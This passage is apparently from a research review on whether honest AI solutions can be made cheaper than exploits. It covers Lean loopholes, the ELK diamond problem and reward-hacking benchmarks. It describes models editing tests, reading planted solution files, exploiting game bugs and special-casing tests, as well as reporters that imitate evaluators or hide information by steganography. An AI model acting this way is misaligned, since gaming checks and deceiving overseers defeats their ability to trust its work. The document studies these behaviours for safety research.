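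Translations into Lean can go wrong in many ways. *FaithSieve* (2026) lists missing assumptions, reversed implications and weakened conclusions, among others. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalise part of the theory of machine learning, three faulty statements survived several rounds of review by AI before people caught them by constructing counterexamples.

More checking in Lean doesn't entirely solve this. A designer could ask for a proof that two formal statements are equivalent, but *Beyond Compilation* (2026) notes that equivalent statements need not make the same claim. For instance, once mathematicians have proved Fermat's Last Theorem, they can prove it equivalent to 1 + 1 = 2, because both are true.

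A correct statement can also leave a loophole if the task is to find an answer and prove it. Suppose a problem asks for all whole numbers x such that x² = 2x. The intended answer is 0 and 2. A system could instead answer "the set of whole numbers x such that x² = 2x" and prove in one line that this is correct. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) warns that Lean checks the proof but not whether the system derived the answer. A designer who notices this loophole can close it by requiring a list of numbers.

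Lean is less able to settle whether a proof meets a goal such as "prove something interesting". In February 2026, members of the Lean community discussed AI-written solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Graders had found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. One participant said that formalisation could help separate these two groups but could do little to decide whether the results were interesting (Zulip Chat Archive, 2026).

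### Broken assumptions and leaking devices

A hardness guarantee can fail without changing what counts as an exploit. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms. The weaknesses had always existed, and discovering them lowered the estimate of C(E) but did not change what counted as breaking the cryptography. Both companies are moving their own systems to newer standards that rely on different mathematics.

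In an earlier case, the line remained clear because nobody needed to debate what counted as a forged signature. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme. The cryptographer Matthew Green observed in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that anyone could check such an attack by running it against a weaker version of HAWK and seeing whether it recovered keys and signed chosen messages.

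An attack can also succeed without disproving any assumption. To decrypt a message, an ElGamal device raises a number to the power of its secret key. A common shortcut is to go through the key one binary digit at a time, doing an extra multiplication for each 1. The secret key 5 is 101 in binary, so someone with a power meter may see extra activity at the first and third digits and work out the key. This is a *side channel*, a leak through a device's physical behaviour.

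The ElGamal proof remains valid, but it covers only adversaries who have just the information provided in the game. Merkle was equally explicit about what the eavesdropper has: the code that both parties run and the values they send. Neither the game nor Merkle's description includes power readings. In the sorting example, the program that opened the file of hidden answers got around the tests in much the same way.

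Cryptographers can respond by defining a new game in which the adversary also sees the power readings. They would have to redesign the device and might need a new proof, but they could keep the winning condition. Voting theorists likewise treat bribery as a separate problem from manipulation, with its own definition of what the briber may do.

### What a research client would have to supply

The designer of a research task could list what a system is allowed to see and do, as a cryptographer does, but would find it much harder to define what counts as winning. In the encryption game, the adversary wins by correctly guessing a coin flip that the challenger has already recorded. In voting theory, the winning condition comes from a ranking of a few candidates, which the theorist assumes the voter already has.

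For research reports, the counterpart of that ranking would be a client's judgement on every report a system might write, settled before the client had read any of them. A theorist could then define an exploit as an accepted report that the client would reject if they knew how the system had produced it, and ask how hard it was to produce one. This would work even if the expert checking the reports never saw the client's judgement, just as an election official never sees the voters' true preferences. But voting theorists can assume a ranking of three candidates, whereas a client may not have a settled view of even the five reports in the earlier example.

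## Can honest answers be made cheaper than answers that merely convince people?

A research client may have no settled view of a report, but many plain questions of fact, such as whether Alice took the train home, have an answer even if the person asking can't find it. Alignment theorists' most developed attempt to favour an intended solution by making it easier than an exploit concerns questions like this. They want an AI system that answers honestly, and they worry about getting one that gives whatever answer people would believe.

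Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described the problem in 2021. Suppose developers show a model a few days of video and ask what happens next, for example whether Alice will take the train home tonight. Human labellers answer the same questions, and training rewards the model for matching them. At least two policies would do well. The *intended policy* works out what will happen and describes it. The *instrumental policy* also works out what will happen, but uses this to predict what the labellers will say. If someone is secretly blackmailing Alice, only the intended policy reveals it when asked.

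In this setting the checker accepts a whole policy instead of a single answer. The intended policy and the instrumental policy both pass, and the instrumental one is the exploit. A policy's difficulty is the length in bits of its shortest description, on the assumption that training favours policies with short descriptions.

Christiano feared that the exploit would be simpler to specify than the intended policy. A model that predicts the world well already contains predictions about people, so the instrumental policy (the exploit) only has to look up what they will say. The intended policy needs rules for translating the model's internal representations into English. In his illustration, the model of the world takes a trillion bits, the rules for honest answers add 10,000, and the lookup adds only 1,000. Labelling mistakes make the problem worse, because a checker that requires a perfect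 match will reject the intended policy over a single mistake.

### Making honesty pay for itself

Christiano's remedy relies on a large overlap between the rules for using English correctly and a description of how English speakers talk. A model that has the rules should therefore need fewer bits to describe the speakers.

He proposed learning in two stages. The first stage covers half of the world model and both ways of answering, but nothing about how people answer questions. This takes N/2 + 11,000 bits. The second stage fills in the rest, including the people, on the condition that the two ways of answering agree on the training questions. If only one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible descriptions of people would produce this agreement, the condition supplies 10,000 bits, and the second stage takes only N/2 − 10,000 more. The total is N + 1,000 bits, exactly as many as the instrumental policy takes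 on its own, so the saving offsets the added length of honest answering but gives it no advantage.

To break the tie, Christiano added a more careful labelling process that catches some of the ordinary labellers' mistakes. A policy that imitates the ordinary labellers then fails on the questions where a mistake was caught. One that imitates the careful process might take 2,000 bits to describe instead of 1,000. Under assumptions he called somewhat heroic, the honest policy wins by about 1,000 bits.

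*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (Hubinger, 2021) describes attacks on the proposal that Hubinger worked on with Christiano. In one attack, a dishonest model can use the free bits for a condition other than agreement, such as requiring its world model to predict one part of each training example from the rest. This may save more bits than agreement does, in which case honesty loses its advantage.

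Developers could block this attack by checking agreement on every possible input, not just the training data. But honest answers should match human answers only where people understand the situation, so the check needs a way to recognise those cases. If it relies on the model's own description of people, the model can describe people who understand nothing, and the check never applies. Hubinger called this the "rocks for brains" problem and thought it basically fatal to that version. Restricting the check to "basic" facts might avoid the problem, provided someone can specify which facts are basic without referring to people. The proposal to make honest answers easier to produce than merely convincing ones would then need a dividing line between basic facts and other facts.

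### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) developed the problem further at the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond. A *predictor* uses camera footage and a plan of action to predict what the camera will show next. A *reporter* has access to the predictor's internal computations and answers questions about what is happening. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, means training the reporter to reveal what the predictor has worked out but the camera doesn't show.

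Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts up a screen in front of the camera with a picture of the diamond on it. To predict the footage for the right reasons, the predictor has to represent the screen somewhere. A reporter could use the predictor's information in either of two ways:

- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's representation into human concepts. If the predictor stores what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports that it is in the thief's bag.
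- The *human simulator* takes only the plan and the footage, and works out what a person would conclude from them. It reports that the diamond is safe.

People can supply reliable training answers only for scenes they understand, and the two reporters give the same answers on those scenes. The training score therefore can't distinguish them, so the authors looked for a way to tell them apart by the resources each one needs.

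They tested each idea with a game in which one player proposes a training method and the other describes a possible situation where it would fail. In their main test case, the predictor and the human each use a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. Each infers the likely values of the hidden variables from the ones it can observe.

### Penalties on complexity and time

A complexity penalty seems at first to favor the direct translator, because it needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, while the human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning.

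If the predictor is very large, the translator may be longer than the human simulator. The simulator's size depends on how people think, but the translator's definitions get longer as the predictor's concepts move away from human ones. Counting the people in a room is easy if the predictor represents solid bodies, harder if it represents molecules, and harder again if it represents atoms or fields. Suppose the simulator takes 50,000 bits, and the translator takes 20,000 for solid bodies and 20,000 more for each further step down. The translator is then shorter than the simulator for molecules, at 40,000 bits, but longer for atoms, at 60,000. Everyone can agree in each case on which reporter is honest, and the comparison fails for atoms only because the honest reporter is longer.

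A better human simulator would also be slower or more complex. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) explains that the simulated people may have AI helpers, who have helpers of their own, and that simulating them all might be too slow or complex to beat the translator. But someone would have to show why it would lose, and that the extra complexity matters for predicting the training data.

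Penalising computation time gives the translator a better chance. The simulator has to do inference in the human model to answer even one question, whereas the translator can look up the answer. Lookup could be slow in a predictor with 10¹³ variables, but the predictor has already done inference, and the translator can reuse the results. A larger predictor does more inference, so the time saved may grow along with the time translation takes.

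Christiano and colleagues found a counterexample here too, though a less discouraging one. If inference in the human model is easy on the training questions, the simulator's running time stays fixed while the translator's keeps growing. Harder questions don't necessarily help. A scene might contain an encrypted message that is practically impossible to decode, but if neither the predictor nor the labellers can read it, neither reporter can answer questions about it. The developers need questions that people can label correctly, that require a lot of computation from a simulator, and that the predictor has already done most of the computation for. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a clever choice of questions would meet these conditions, and they left the problem open.

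They also tried penalizing the reporter for using results that appear late in the predictor's computation. The translator can answer once the predictor has worked out where the diamond is, but the simulator needs the finished footage. A third reporter avoids the penalty by stopping as soon as it can show that *either* the diamond is safe *or* a person will believe it is. Suppose a competent thief rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond in place, and only later decides whether to steal it. Once the camera is rigged, a person is bound to believe that the diamond is safe, so this reporter can immediately say that it is. It answers before the translator, which has to wait for the thief's decision, and it is wrong if the thief steals the diamond.

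Another idea, very close to hardness-based specification, is to compare the reporter's answers across many randomly chosen scenes and penalise inconsistencies. A dishonest reporter then has to stay consistent across a huge number of situations, so answering honestly might take the least work. Christiano and colleagues suspected that a reporter could still learn to look consistent by the standards people can apply, and that the work this takes would depend mainly on the human model, not on the size of the predictor. They described this argument as far from watertight. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that there is a method that works however training shapes the AI.

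### Inexpensive disguises

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new proposals. It received 197 and paid out $274,000, but it still had counterexamples to the main families of proposals.

Many of these counterexamples start with a human simulator that has a much lower penalty than the direct translator and add a small disguise. Let s be the simulator's penalty, t the translator's, and d the penalty the disguise adds. Training favors the disguised simulator whenever s + d < t, so a new penalty term is useful only if it raises d to at least t − s.

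One group of proposals rewarded reporters whose answers varied with the predictor's internal state. A human simulator uses only the plan and the footage, so its answers shouldn't vary when only the hidden facts do. But it can use the predictor's state as a random seed, the starting number from which a program generates apparently random choices, to pick one of the stories that a person would find consistent with the footage. Its answers then depend on the state of the vault without describing it, and this takes very little extra computation.

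Other proposals aimed to detect the human simulator by checking whether another AI could use its workings to predict human behaviour, but a simulator can scramble its own code to make it hard to adapt to another purpose. Others rewarded reporters whose answers were useful to a second AI, on the theory that true answers carry more useful information. A reporter can get around this with steganography, which means hiding a message inside something innocent, such as its choice of wording or made-up answers about things nobody can check, like what is happening on the far side of the moon.

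Giving dishonest answers that convince people can take a lot of computation. One prizewinning proposal compresses the predictor's state until it can answer a set of questions but no longer allows anyone to reconstruct the footage. The simplest way for a dishonest system to do this is to estimate the probability a person would assign to every possible world. With 40 yes-or-no questions, that means over a trillion combinations of answers. The Alignment Research Center accepted that this seems to make a bad reporter's job harder, although there may be shortcuts.

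Some entrants proposed training a model on a series of increasingly careful evaluators, hoping it would extrapolate to the truth. The model could instead learn to imitate an evaluator slightly better than the best one in training, who still misses some tampering. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses a similar idea. It tells a language model during training how good the oversight is, and at deployment tries to draw out what the model has learned about an "ideal" evaluator. No training example can come from such an evaluator, so the method relies on the model extending the pattern in the intended direction.

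### Is "honest" clear enough to compare?

All these arguments rely on a distinction between an honest policy and a dishonest one. A commenter on Christiano's 2021 proposal objected that the difference was "massively underspecified". The commenter said that Christiano had given no way to tell real answers from fake ones, and that because people set up the whole process, any "real" answer is ultimately a human answer.

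Christiano replied that nobody has a precise general definition of answering honestly, but everyone can see that it differs from saying what a person would say, because people can be mistaken or manipulated. Suppose an intruder enters a data centre and alters the surveillance logs to remove all trace of the visit. If a model then says that no one entered, its answer is wrong in a way that could contribute to a disaster. Christiano sees the training algorithms and concrete stories about how they could go wrong as fundamental, and thinks shared concepts can develop from those, as they do in mathematics.

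The commenter then changed the example so that the only person who entered was an authorised employee. In that case, "no one entered" might be a reasonable answer to a question about a security breach. The commenter thought Christiano's distinction could screen out some obviously wrong answers but would not be enough on its own.

Christiano's reply is enough to show that a proposal fails. If no margin is required, the hardness comparison depends only on the label of the easiest accepted policy. If that policy conceals the intruder, the comparison fails however people label the borderline cases, so showing the failure doesn't require a general definition of honesty.

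Clear cases are less helpful for showing that a proposal works. Suppose three policies pass training, with these invented costs:

| Policy | Cost in bits |
|---|---|
| Reads "no one" as "no intruder" | 9,000 |
| Reports everyone who entered | 10,000 |
| Says what the labellers would believe | 12,000 |

The policy that reports everyone is clearly honest, and the one that imitates the labellers is clearly an exploit. The exploit is the harder of the two, but training would tend to find the easiest policy, a third one that reads "no one" as "no intruder", perhaps because the predictor already keeps track of intruders. Its answers are fine when a guard asks about a break-in, but they could get an employee killed when a firefighter asks whether anyone is inside. Whether honest answers are easier than exploits depends on which label we give this third policy, and we can't work that out from the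 two clear cases.

Christiano and colleagues avoid such disputes by asking only for answers to questions whose right answer would be unambiguous to someone who understood what was happening. If an AI makes a strawberry from scratch, they want the reporter to reveal that the object didn't grow on a plant, but they don't require it to say whether the object is "really" a strawberry. Similarly, if someone replaces a chair piece by piece, people may disagree about whether it is still the same chair, but it is plainly wrong to say that nothing has happened to it.

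They argue that such answers may be enough for safety, because a system that acts only on unambiguous judgements could keep people safe while they work out what they want. This is plausible for the diamond, but it doesn't make the whole comparison well-defined. Deciding which questions are unambiguous also involves borderline cases, and a policy that is honest on the clear questions can give any answer to the rest.

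Open questions cause a further problem. In the discussion of Hubinger's post, a reader pointed out that people can be confident about how many chairs are in a room, but not about which of two answers to "How should I go about designing a chair?" is better. Much of answering well is choosing which true things to say. The reader also asked what an honest policy should do with human testimony. We don't want it to repeat what Alice says under blackmail, but what if she is frightened, slightly anxious or unusually optimistic?

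Christiano suggested asking people only whether one answer is much worse than another, and training the model to avoid answers that are definitely wrong. Questions about usefulness could come later, perhaps through a debate that draws on the model's answers to simple factual questions. The reader thought this would leave the developers with a similar problem, since they would now have to distinguish judging honestly from predicting human judgements.

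An honest reporter would still be very useful to the research client. If someone thought to ask how many times the system ran the experiment, the answer "twenty" would expose selective reporting. But the client would have to decide whether reporting the best of twenty runs was acceptable. Christiano and colleagues say it is far outside the narrow problem to ask an AI how good an action's consequences are.

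### Other dictionaries that fit

The direct translator is supposed to be honest because it reads its answers from the predictor's internal state. One critic, drawing on mathematical logic, argues that this isn't enough. A translator is in effect a dictionary that links words to parts of the predictor, and training searches for a dictionary that makes the labellers' answers true. Many dictionaries may do so, and one of them might link "diamond" to the part of the predictor that represents eggs.

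As a rough example, suppose a predictor has 100,000 internal on/off signals that behave like independent coin flips, and the labellers have answered ten yes-or-no questions about the diamond. Each signal has a one in 1,024 chance of matching all ten answers, so about 98 signals will match by luck. With twenty answers, probably none will. But if the dictionary can also test whether two signals are equal, there are about five billion pairs to test, and nearly 5,000 of them will match all twenty answers.

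More data and a preference for short dictionaries would eliminate most accidental matches. The critic is more worried about a translator that builds its dictionary to fit answers already chosen. Logicians can construct an interpretation that makes any consistent set of sentences true, at least in first-order logic, the standard formal language for such work. A translator might learn to do something similar, interpreting the predictor in whatever way makes the labellers' answers true. Its answers would be faithful to its dictionary but no more informative than a human simulator's.

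Developers want answers that are true under the *intended* interpretation. Logicians use this phrase too, but their theory doesn't explain what makes an interpretation the intended one. The critic suggests training the reporter on the judgements of experts who study the insides of neural networks, so that the predictor's structure affects which answers earn reward. Those experts would then be drawing the line between exploits and the intended solution, and the reporter would also learn their systematic mistakes.

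Christiano encountered a similar difficulty in *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, written before the ELK report. In that post, honest answering depends on a map from the AI's model of the world to the human's. He assumed that the human's model was rich enough for an intended map to make sense, but worried that this map might be so complicated that answers that merely convince people would be easier to produce. The logician's objection is that the training data may not single out the intended map.

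### Honesty in a causal diagram

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formally define the problem using *causal influence diagrams*. These diagrams show how the variables in a situation affect one another, what an agent observes when it makes a decision, and what earns it reward.

In the main example, an AI answers questions about the weather. It sees measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, but nobody measures sunshine. Each question names a variable, and the answer gives its value. An answer is *truthful* if the value is correct. It is *honest* if the value is the most probable one according to the AI's own model, given what it observes. An honest answer can therefore be wrong, as when a football referee trusts a usually reliable linesman who has made a mistake.

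The definition is exact, although some people might draw the line elsewhere. If the AI gives sunshine a probability of 40%, cloud 35% and rain 25%, "sunny" counts as the honest answer, even though the AI gives a 60% probability that it is not sunny. The paper acknowledges that other readings of the question would require other definitions.

Friedl and colleagues prove that if an evaluator makes mistakes that an AI can learn to predict, every fully capable AI will learn to reproduce the evaluator's judgements instead of answering honestly. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make them in some other situation, a method that doesn't favour any one of several equally capable agents may produce one that imitates the evaluator.

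This impossibility result doesn't rule out hardness-based specification, because a penalty on complexity or running time can break the indifference between two agents that earn the same reward. If the honest agent is simpler or faster, the penalty favours it. The theorem explains why developers might need such a penalty, but it doesn't show that the honest agent would be simpler or faster.

The definition also assumes away much of the difficulty of translating between the human's concepts and the AI's. The AI's model and the true model of the environment contain the same variables, each variable has a unique name, and every question refers unambiguously to one of them. The human's "diamond" is therefore already in the AI's model under the same name and needs no translation. This gives the definition its sharp line, but it also removes the problem that defeated the complexity penalty, which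 was that the translator's definitions kept growing. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in one's model of the world.

For a research report, the diagram would need a variable such as "useful to the client", and someone would have to specify what determines its value. Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing the hidden fact themselves. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes models that researchers trained to use a secret, such as a particular word or the user's gender, while denying any knowledge of it. Because the researchers chose the secret, they know which answer is honest.

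## What do experiments show when the line is built into the task?

Several groups have studied reward hacking by planting a loophole in a task, just as researchers can hide a secret in a model, so that they know which runs exploit it. They define in advance what counts as an exploit, make either the intended solution or the exploit harder, and count how often models cheat.

### Making honest work harder

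Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gave 13 models multi-step jobs such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Each step has a standard version and a hard one. The hard version can have up to ten times as much data, more decoy files and tighter limits on time and memory, but it has the same shortcuts. These changes roughly doubled the median length of successful runs that used no shortcuts, from 12 tool calls to 23.

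All 13 models cheated more on the hard versions. These are five of them:

| Model | Exploit rate, standard | Exploit rate, hard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

If each model's rate had been as likely to fall as to rise, the chance of all 13 rising would have been one in 8,192. Thaman is more cautious about individual models. A run could cost $5 to $50, so each model worked through only 40 task instances outside the longer chains, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rise is not statistically significant on its own. The direction of the change is more informative than the rates. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and *EvalSafetyGap* warns against pooling such rates across benchmarks because they depend on the tasks and on the software that runs the agent.

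The time limit changed along with the amount of honest work. Under a tighter limit, an honest agent may be unable to finish, leaving it to choose between cheating and failing. The medians exclude every honest run that failed, so they probably understate how much harder the hard versions were.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* varied difficulty more cleanly, using three puzzles with five levels each. In Wordle, where the player has to find a five-letter word, the number of guesses allowed fell from six to two. A sliding-tile puzzle was shuffled with 5 to 50 random moves, and the Tower of Hanoi had three to seven discs. Each puzzle had two planted loopholes: a file containing the solution, and a bug in the game's code, which the agent could read. A program flagged an exploit whenever an agent opened the file or used the bug, so nobody had to judge the runs afterwards.

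In the Tower of Hanoi, the exploit's advantage grows with the number of discs. The player moves a stack of discs to another peg, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The planted bug allows larger discs on smaller ones, so the player can pile all but the largest disc on the spare peg, move the largest across, and then move the others on top of it. This takes 2n − 1 moves.

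| Discs | Fewest moves within the rules | Fewest moves with the bug |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 4 | 15 | 7 |
| 5 | 31 | 9 |
| 6 | 63 | 11 |
| 7 | 127 | 13 |

The agent must also find the bug, which takes about the same amount of reading at every level, so the exploit is worth less effort when it saves two moves than when it saves 114. Across most of the five models and three puzzles, the rate of hacking rose steadily with difficulty. Each combination of model, puzzle and level had only ten runs, so the individual rates are coarse.

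In Wordle, taking away guesses makes the honest work less likely to succeed without making it longer. With two guesses left, one model read the game's code and noticed that the game filled out short guesses with letters from the secret word. It then planned to submit a single letter. Models may therefore be responding to the prospect of failure as much as to the amount of work.

*Breaking Bad* (2026) tracked an internal signal that a task was going badly, and counted a hack as starting with the first edit to a test or a call to a planted function. In a Qwen model, the signal rose before a hack, and the rise seemed to matter more than the signal's level. A Gemma model showed a smaller effect. The planted-function test had only five hacking runs from Qwen, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

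### Making exploits harder

Thaman also ran the tasks with four defences. These removed files that held information for the grader, randomised intermediate results, checked that the agent had carried out each step, and moved the grader out of reach, with stricter rules about what it would accept. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely moved, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The defences therefore made cheating much harder without making honest work noticeably harder, which is about as close as any of these experiments comes to hardness-based specification in practice.

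Each defence on its own left an exploit rate between 3.8% and 5.2%. All four together did slightly better than the 1.3% or so that would have remained if each had blocked its share of exploits independently. But some of the defences closed loopholes altogether. In the log-filtering task, o3 had copied the answers from a folder meant for the grader. Thaman removed the folder, which made that exploit impossible, and the agent then filtered the log honestly. This result supports ordinary patching at least as well as it supports leaving loopholes open but hard to exploit.

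The 0.8% figure also depends on the fixed rules that sorted the logs. The audit that found three borderline cases among 50 flagged runs also examined 50 unflagged ones and found no missed exploits. That doesn't rule out a modest number of misses, because even if 2% of unflagged runs contained an exploit, a sample of 50 would have a 36% chance of including none. Thaman treats the reported rates as lower bounds and expects hardening to bring diminishing returns as models find subtler exploits.

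*Hack-Verifiable Environments* left the loophole open and varied how hard it was to use. In Wordle, it tested six levels of concealment for the solution file, with 30 runs per model at each level. At the easiest level, the prompt told the agent where the file was. At the hardest, the file was encrypted and the key was in a separate folder. Three of the five models hacked steadily less often as the file became harder to reach. The other two, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5, hacked every time at the easiest level and never at any other.

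The agents' behaviour at the easiest level is hard to interpret. An agent that opens a file after the prompt has pointed it out may reasonably take that as permission. The program still records an exploit, because the designers listed reading the file as one.

These experiments all tested finished models, whereas hardness-based specification is mainly meant to affect what a model learns in training. Wang and colleagues tested its effect on learning by training a small Qwen model on maths problems that came with a hint containing the correct answer. In one condition the hint stated the answer directly, such as 12. In the others the model had to do one, two or three steps of arithmetic to get it. With two steps, 12 might appear as 3 × 3 + 3.

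With the plain hint, the model earned almost full reward after a few training steps. Each extra step of arithmetic made the exploit harder and delayed hacking, but the model still learned to hack and ended up near full reward in all four versions.

Wang and colleagues take this as support for their premise that a model hacks when the loophole is easier than the task. That seems right, but even the hardest hint needed only three steps of arithmetic, which is probably much less work than solving the problem. The experiment therefore compares four exploits that were all easier than the intended solution. It doesn't test what happens when an exploit is harder, which is the case that matters here. Doubling an exploit's difficulty may only delay when the model finds it during training.

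### Measuring effort by cutting the reasoning short

The length of a model's written reasoning is a poor measure of effort, because a model can copy an answer and then write a long justification for it. Wang and colleagues' detector therefore cuts the reasoning short and forces the model to answer. For maths problems, they sampled five answers at each cut-off point and averaged the reward. The table uses invented numbers to show how this might look for two responses.

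| Share of reasoning kept | Average reward, copying the hint | Average reward, solving the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2 | 0 |
| 25% | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 |
| 75% | 1 | 0.4 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

The score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of reasoning kept, so it is higher when the reward is available earlier. Here the copied answer scores 0.9 and the honest one about 0.28. The detector flags a response as hacking if its score is above the same model's average before training.

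To test the detector, Wang and colleagues needed labels that didn't depend on it. When the loophole was a hint containing the correct answer, they replaced that answer with a wrong one and checked whether the model now failed. In another version of the maths task, the checker accepted any negative number as well as the right answer, so they rescored the responses with a checker without that loophole. Both tests are *counterfactual*, meaning that they measure what would have happened without the loophole. In one set of experiments, the detector scored close to 1 on maths, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms, while an AI monitor that read the model's reasoning levelled off at about 0.7. On programming tasks, the detector scored about 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1.

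A counterfactual test requires someone to know what the task looks like without the loophole, such as the same maths problem without the leaked answer. The wrong-hint test draws the line so that a model counts as a hacker if it trusts the hint and gets the answer wrong, even if it could have solved the problem unaided.

Low effort alone is not a reliable sign of an exploit, so it can't replace the labels. A model may also know the answer to an easy question long before it stops writing, and Wang and colleagues warn that this can inflate the score. Defining an exploit as an accepted output that took little effort would make the hardness comparison circular, because exploits would be easier than intended solutions by definition and no designer could make them harder.

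### Hacks that work on every task

The hint experiment also favoured the exploit in that the same trick worked on every problem. In *Preliminary Thoughts On Reward Hacking* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge distinguishes intricate hacks from simple, general ones. An agent playing an Atari game might discover that one strange sequence of moves triggers a bug in the emulator and produces an enormous score. That sequence takes a long time to describe and is almost certainly useless in any other game. A simple hack, such as finding the file that contains the tests and editing it so that they always pass, can be described in one sentence and works on a great many programming tasks.

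Neural networks seem biased toward simple solutions, so training on more varied tasks should make intricate hacks less of a problem, but the same bias makes simple hacks more of one. Suppose that a general trick takes 500 training steps to learn and works on 1,000 tasks, while each intricate hack takes 50 steps and works on only one. Hacking all 1,000 tasks then takes 500 steps with the general trick and 50,000 with intricate hacks. A designer who compares them on a single task would find that the general trick takes ten times as many steps to learn, although it takes a hundredth as many over the whole of training.

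Similarly, when agents in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* played ten games of Wordle in a single run and remembered the earlier ones, a model that had hacked once almost always hacked again. Finding the file is most of the work, and an agent that remembers earlier games has to find it only once. This is a simpler explanation than calling hacking "addictive", as the paper does.

Where a simple hack exists, Millidge describes the wanted behaviour as only *metastable*. It may last for a while, but enough training and exploration will turn it into hacking, much as a strong enough push sends a ball from a shallow dip into a deeper one beside it. Designers can limit the training or make hacking harder. Millidge says that if hacking becomes harder than solving the problem in the desired way, "then we win", which amounts to hardness-based specification, though Millidge doesn't use that term.

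Millidge offers these as early thoughts, without experiments, and is not confident that designers can keep the advantage. A superintelligent system asked to write quicksort, a standard sorting method, would probably just write it, since deceiving the evaluators would be harder. But people will want to use such systems for work at the limit of the systems' abilities, where honest solutions are hardest. Thaman's results are consistent with this, on a much smaller scale.

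In Millidge's account, whether a hack counts as simple or intricate depends on how complex the wanted behaviour is. Playing an Atari game normally and fixing a bug are clear enough goals to serve as the standard. For a less definite goal, someone would have to define the wanted behaviour before applying the distinction.

### When every pass is an exploit

Another way to get a sharp line is to set tasks that nobody can complete honestly. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. For example, a task might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to reject 7. In one version they changed the expected result of a single test, and in the other they added a test that contradicted an existing one. They told the models to prioritise the instructions over the tests,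 so any program that passed the tests violated the instructions.

Cheating is the only way to pass these tasks, so in the notation of the hardness comparison, the set I is empty and C(I) is infinite. The comparison fails on every such task, however hard the exploits are. The experiment can't show whether making an exploit harder than the honest solution would work, but it does show how often models cheat when they can't pass honestly. On tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of those with one altered test and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On short programming puzzles with one altered test, it passed 2.9%. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) counted 42 successful hacks in 103 runs of a newer model, Qwen3.5-27B, on the puzzles.

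Some of the exploits took ingenuity. When a test required one value to equal two different pieces of text, GPT-5 wrote a type of object that counted as equal to any text. Claude models mostly edited the tests, although the prompt forbade it. Making the tests read-only therefore helped most with models like Claude Opus 4.1. Other exploits, such as writing special cases for particular tests, still worked.

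Models cheated more on the impossible versions of tasks that had originally been easy. This seems at first to conflict with Thaman's result, because the opposite might be expected if harder work leads to more cheating. But honest success was impossible on all these tasks, so only the difficulty of cheating could vary. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a model may need to understand a complicated codebase before it can cheat on it. If so, the easier tasks also had easier exploits, and the result fits the hardness comparison. They offered this explanation after seeing the result and did not test it separately.

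The wording of the prompt had a much larger effect. On the puzzles with contradictory tests, the loosest prompt told models to follow the specification, pass all the tests and leave the tests unmodified. With that prompt, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated on more than 85% of the tasks. The strictest prompt told them to stop and explain if they found a flawed test, and not to tailor the code to pass it. GPT-5's cheating rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%. The tests and the exploits were the same under both prompts, but the strictest prompt stated more clearly where the line was.

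Under the loosest prompt, it isn't obvious that the models did anything wrong. The prompt included instructions to pass all the tests and to follow a specification that the tests contradicted, so the models had to disobey one instruction. The experimenters count a pass as cheating, but it might also reflect a guess that the user cared more about the tests.

Letting models end a task by flagging it for a human also reduced cheating. On the contradictory software tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, although Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The option gave models an alternative to trying again until something passed, without making it easier or harder to pass honestly or to cheat.

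Drawing the line took some work even here, because a language model wrote the altered tests and some of them could be passed honestly. On the software tasks, Zhong and colleagues removed any test that the original fix or an empty change could pass, which eliminated 8.8% of the single-test alterations. They could not run this check on the puzzles because they had no standard solutions for them.

A few passes are also ambiguous. In one task, Claude Opus 4.1 had to replace two outdated option names in a database tool. The altered test required the outdated name to take priority when a user supplied both. The model wrote code that did this and justified it as backward compatibility, and an AI monitor accepted the explanation. The run counts as an exploit by construction, but Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

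### Loopholes that nobody planted

Together, these experiments are good evidence that relative difficulty affects how often models cheat. The effect appears whether experimenters change the honest work or the exploit, and it appears in puzzles, programming and data tasks. But the experimenters could observe it only because they had already labelled the runs, and with different labels the same runs might show the opposite effect.

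Suppose 100 agents attempt an easy task and 100 attempt a hard one, with these invented results:

| What the agent does | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites the grading script | 4 | 9 |
| Copies from a solved example left in the folder | 20 | 8 |

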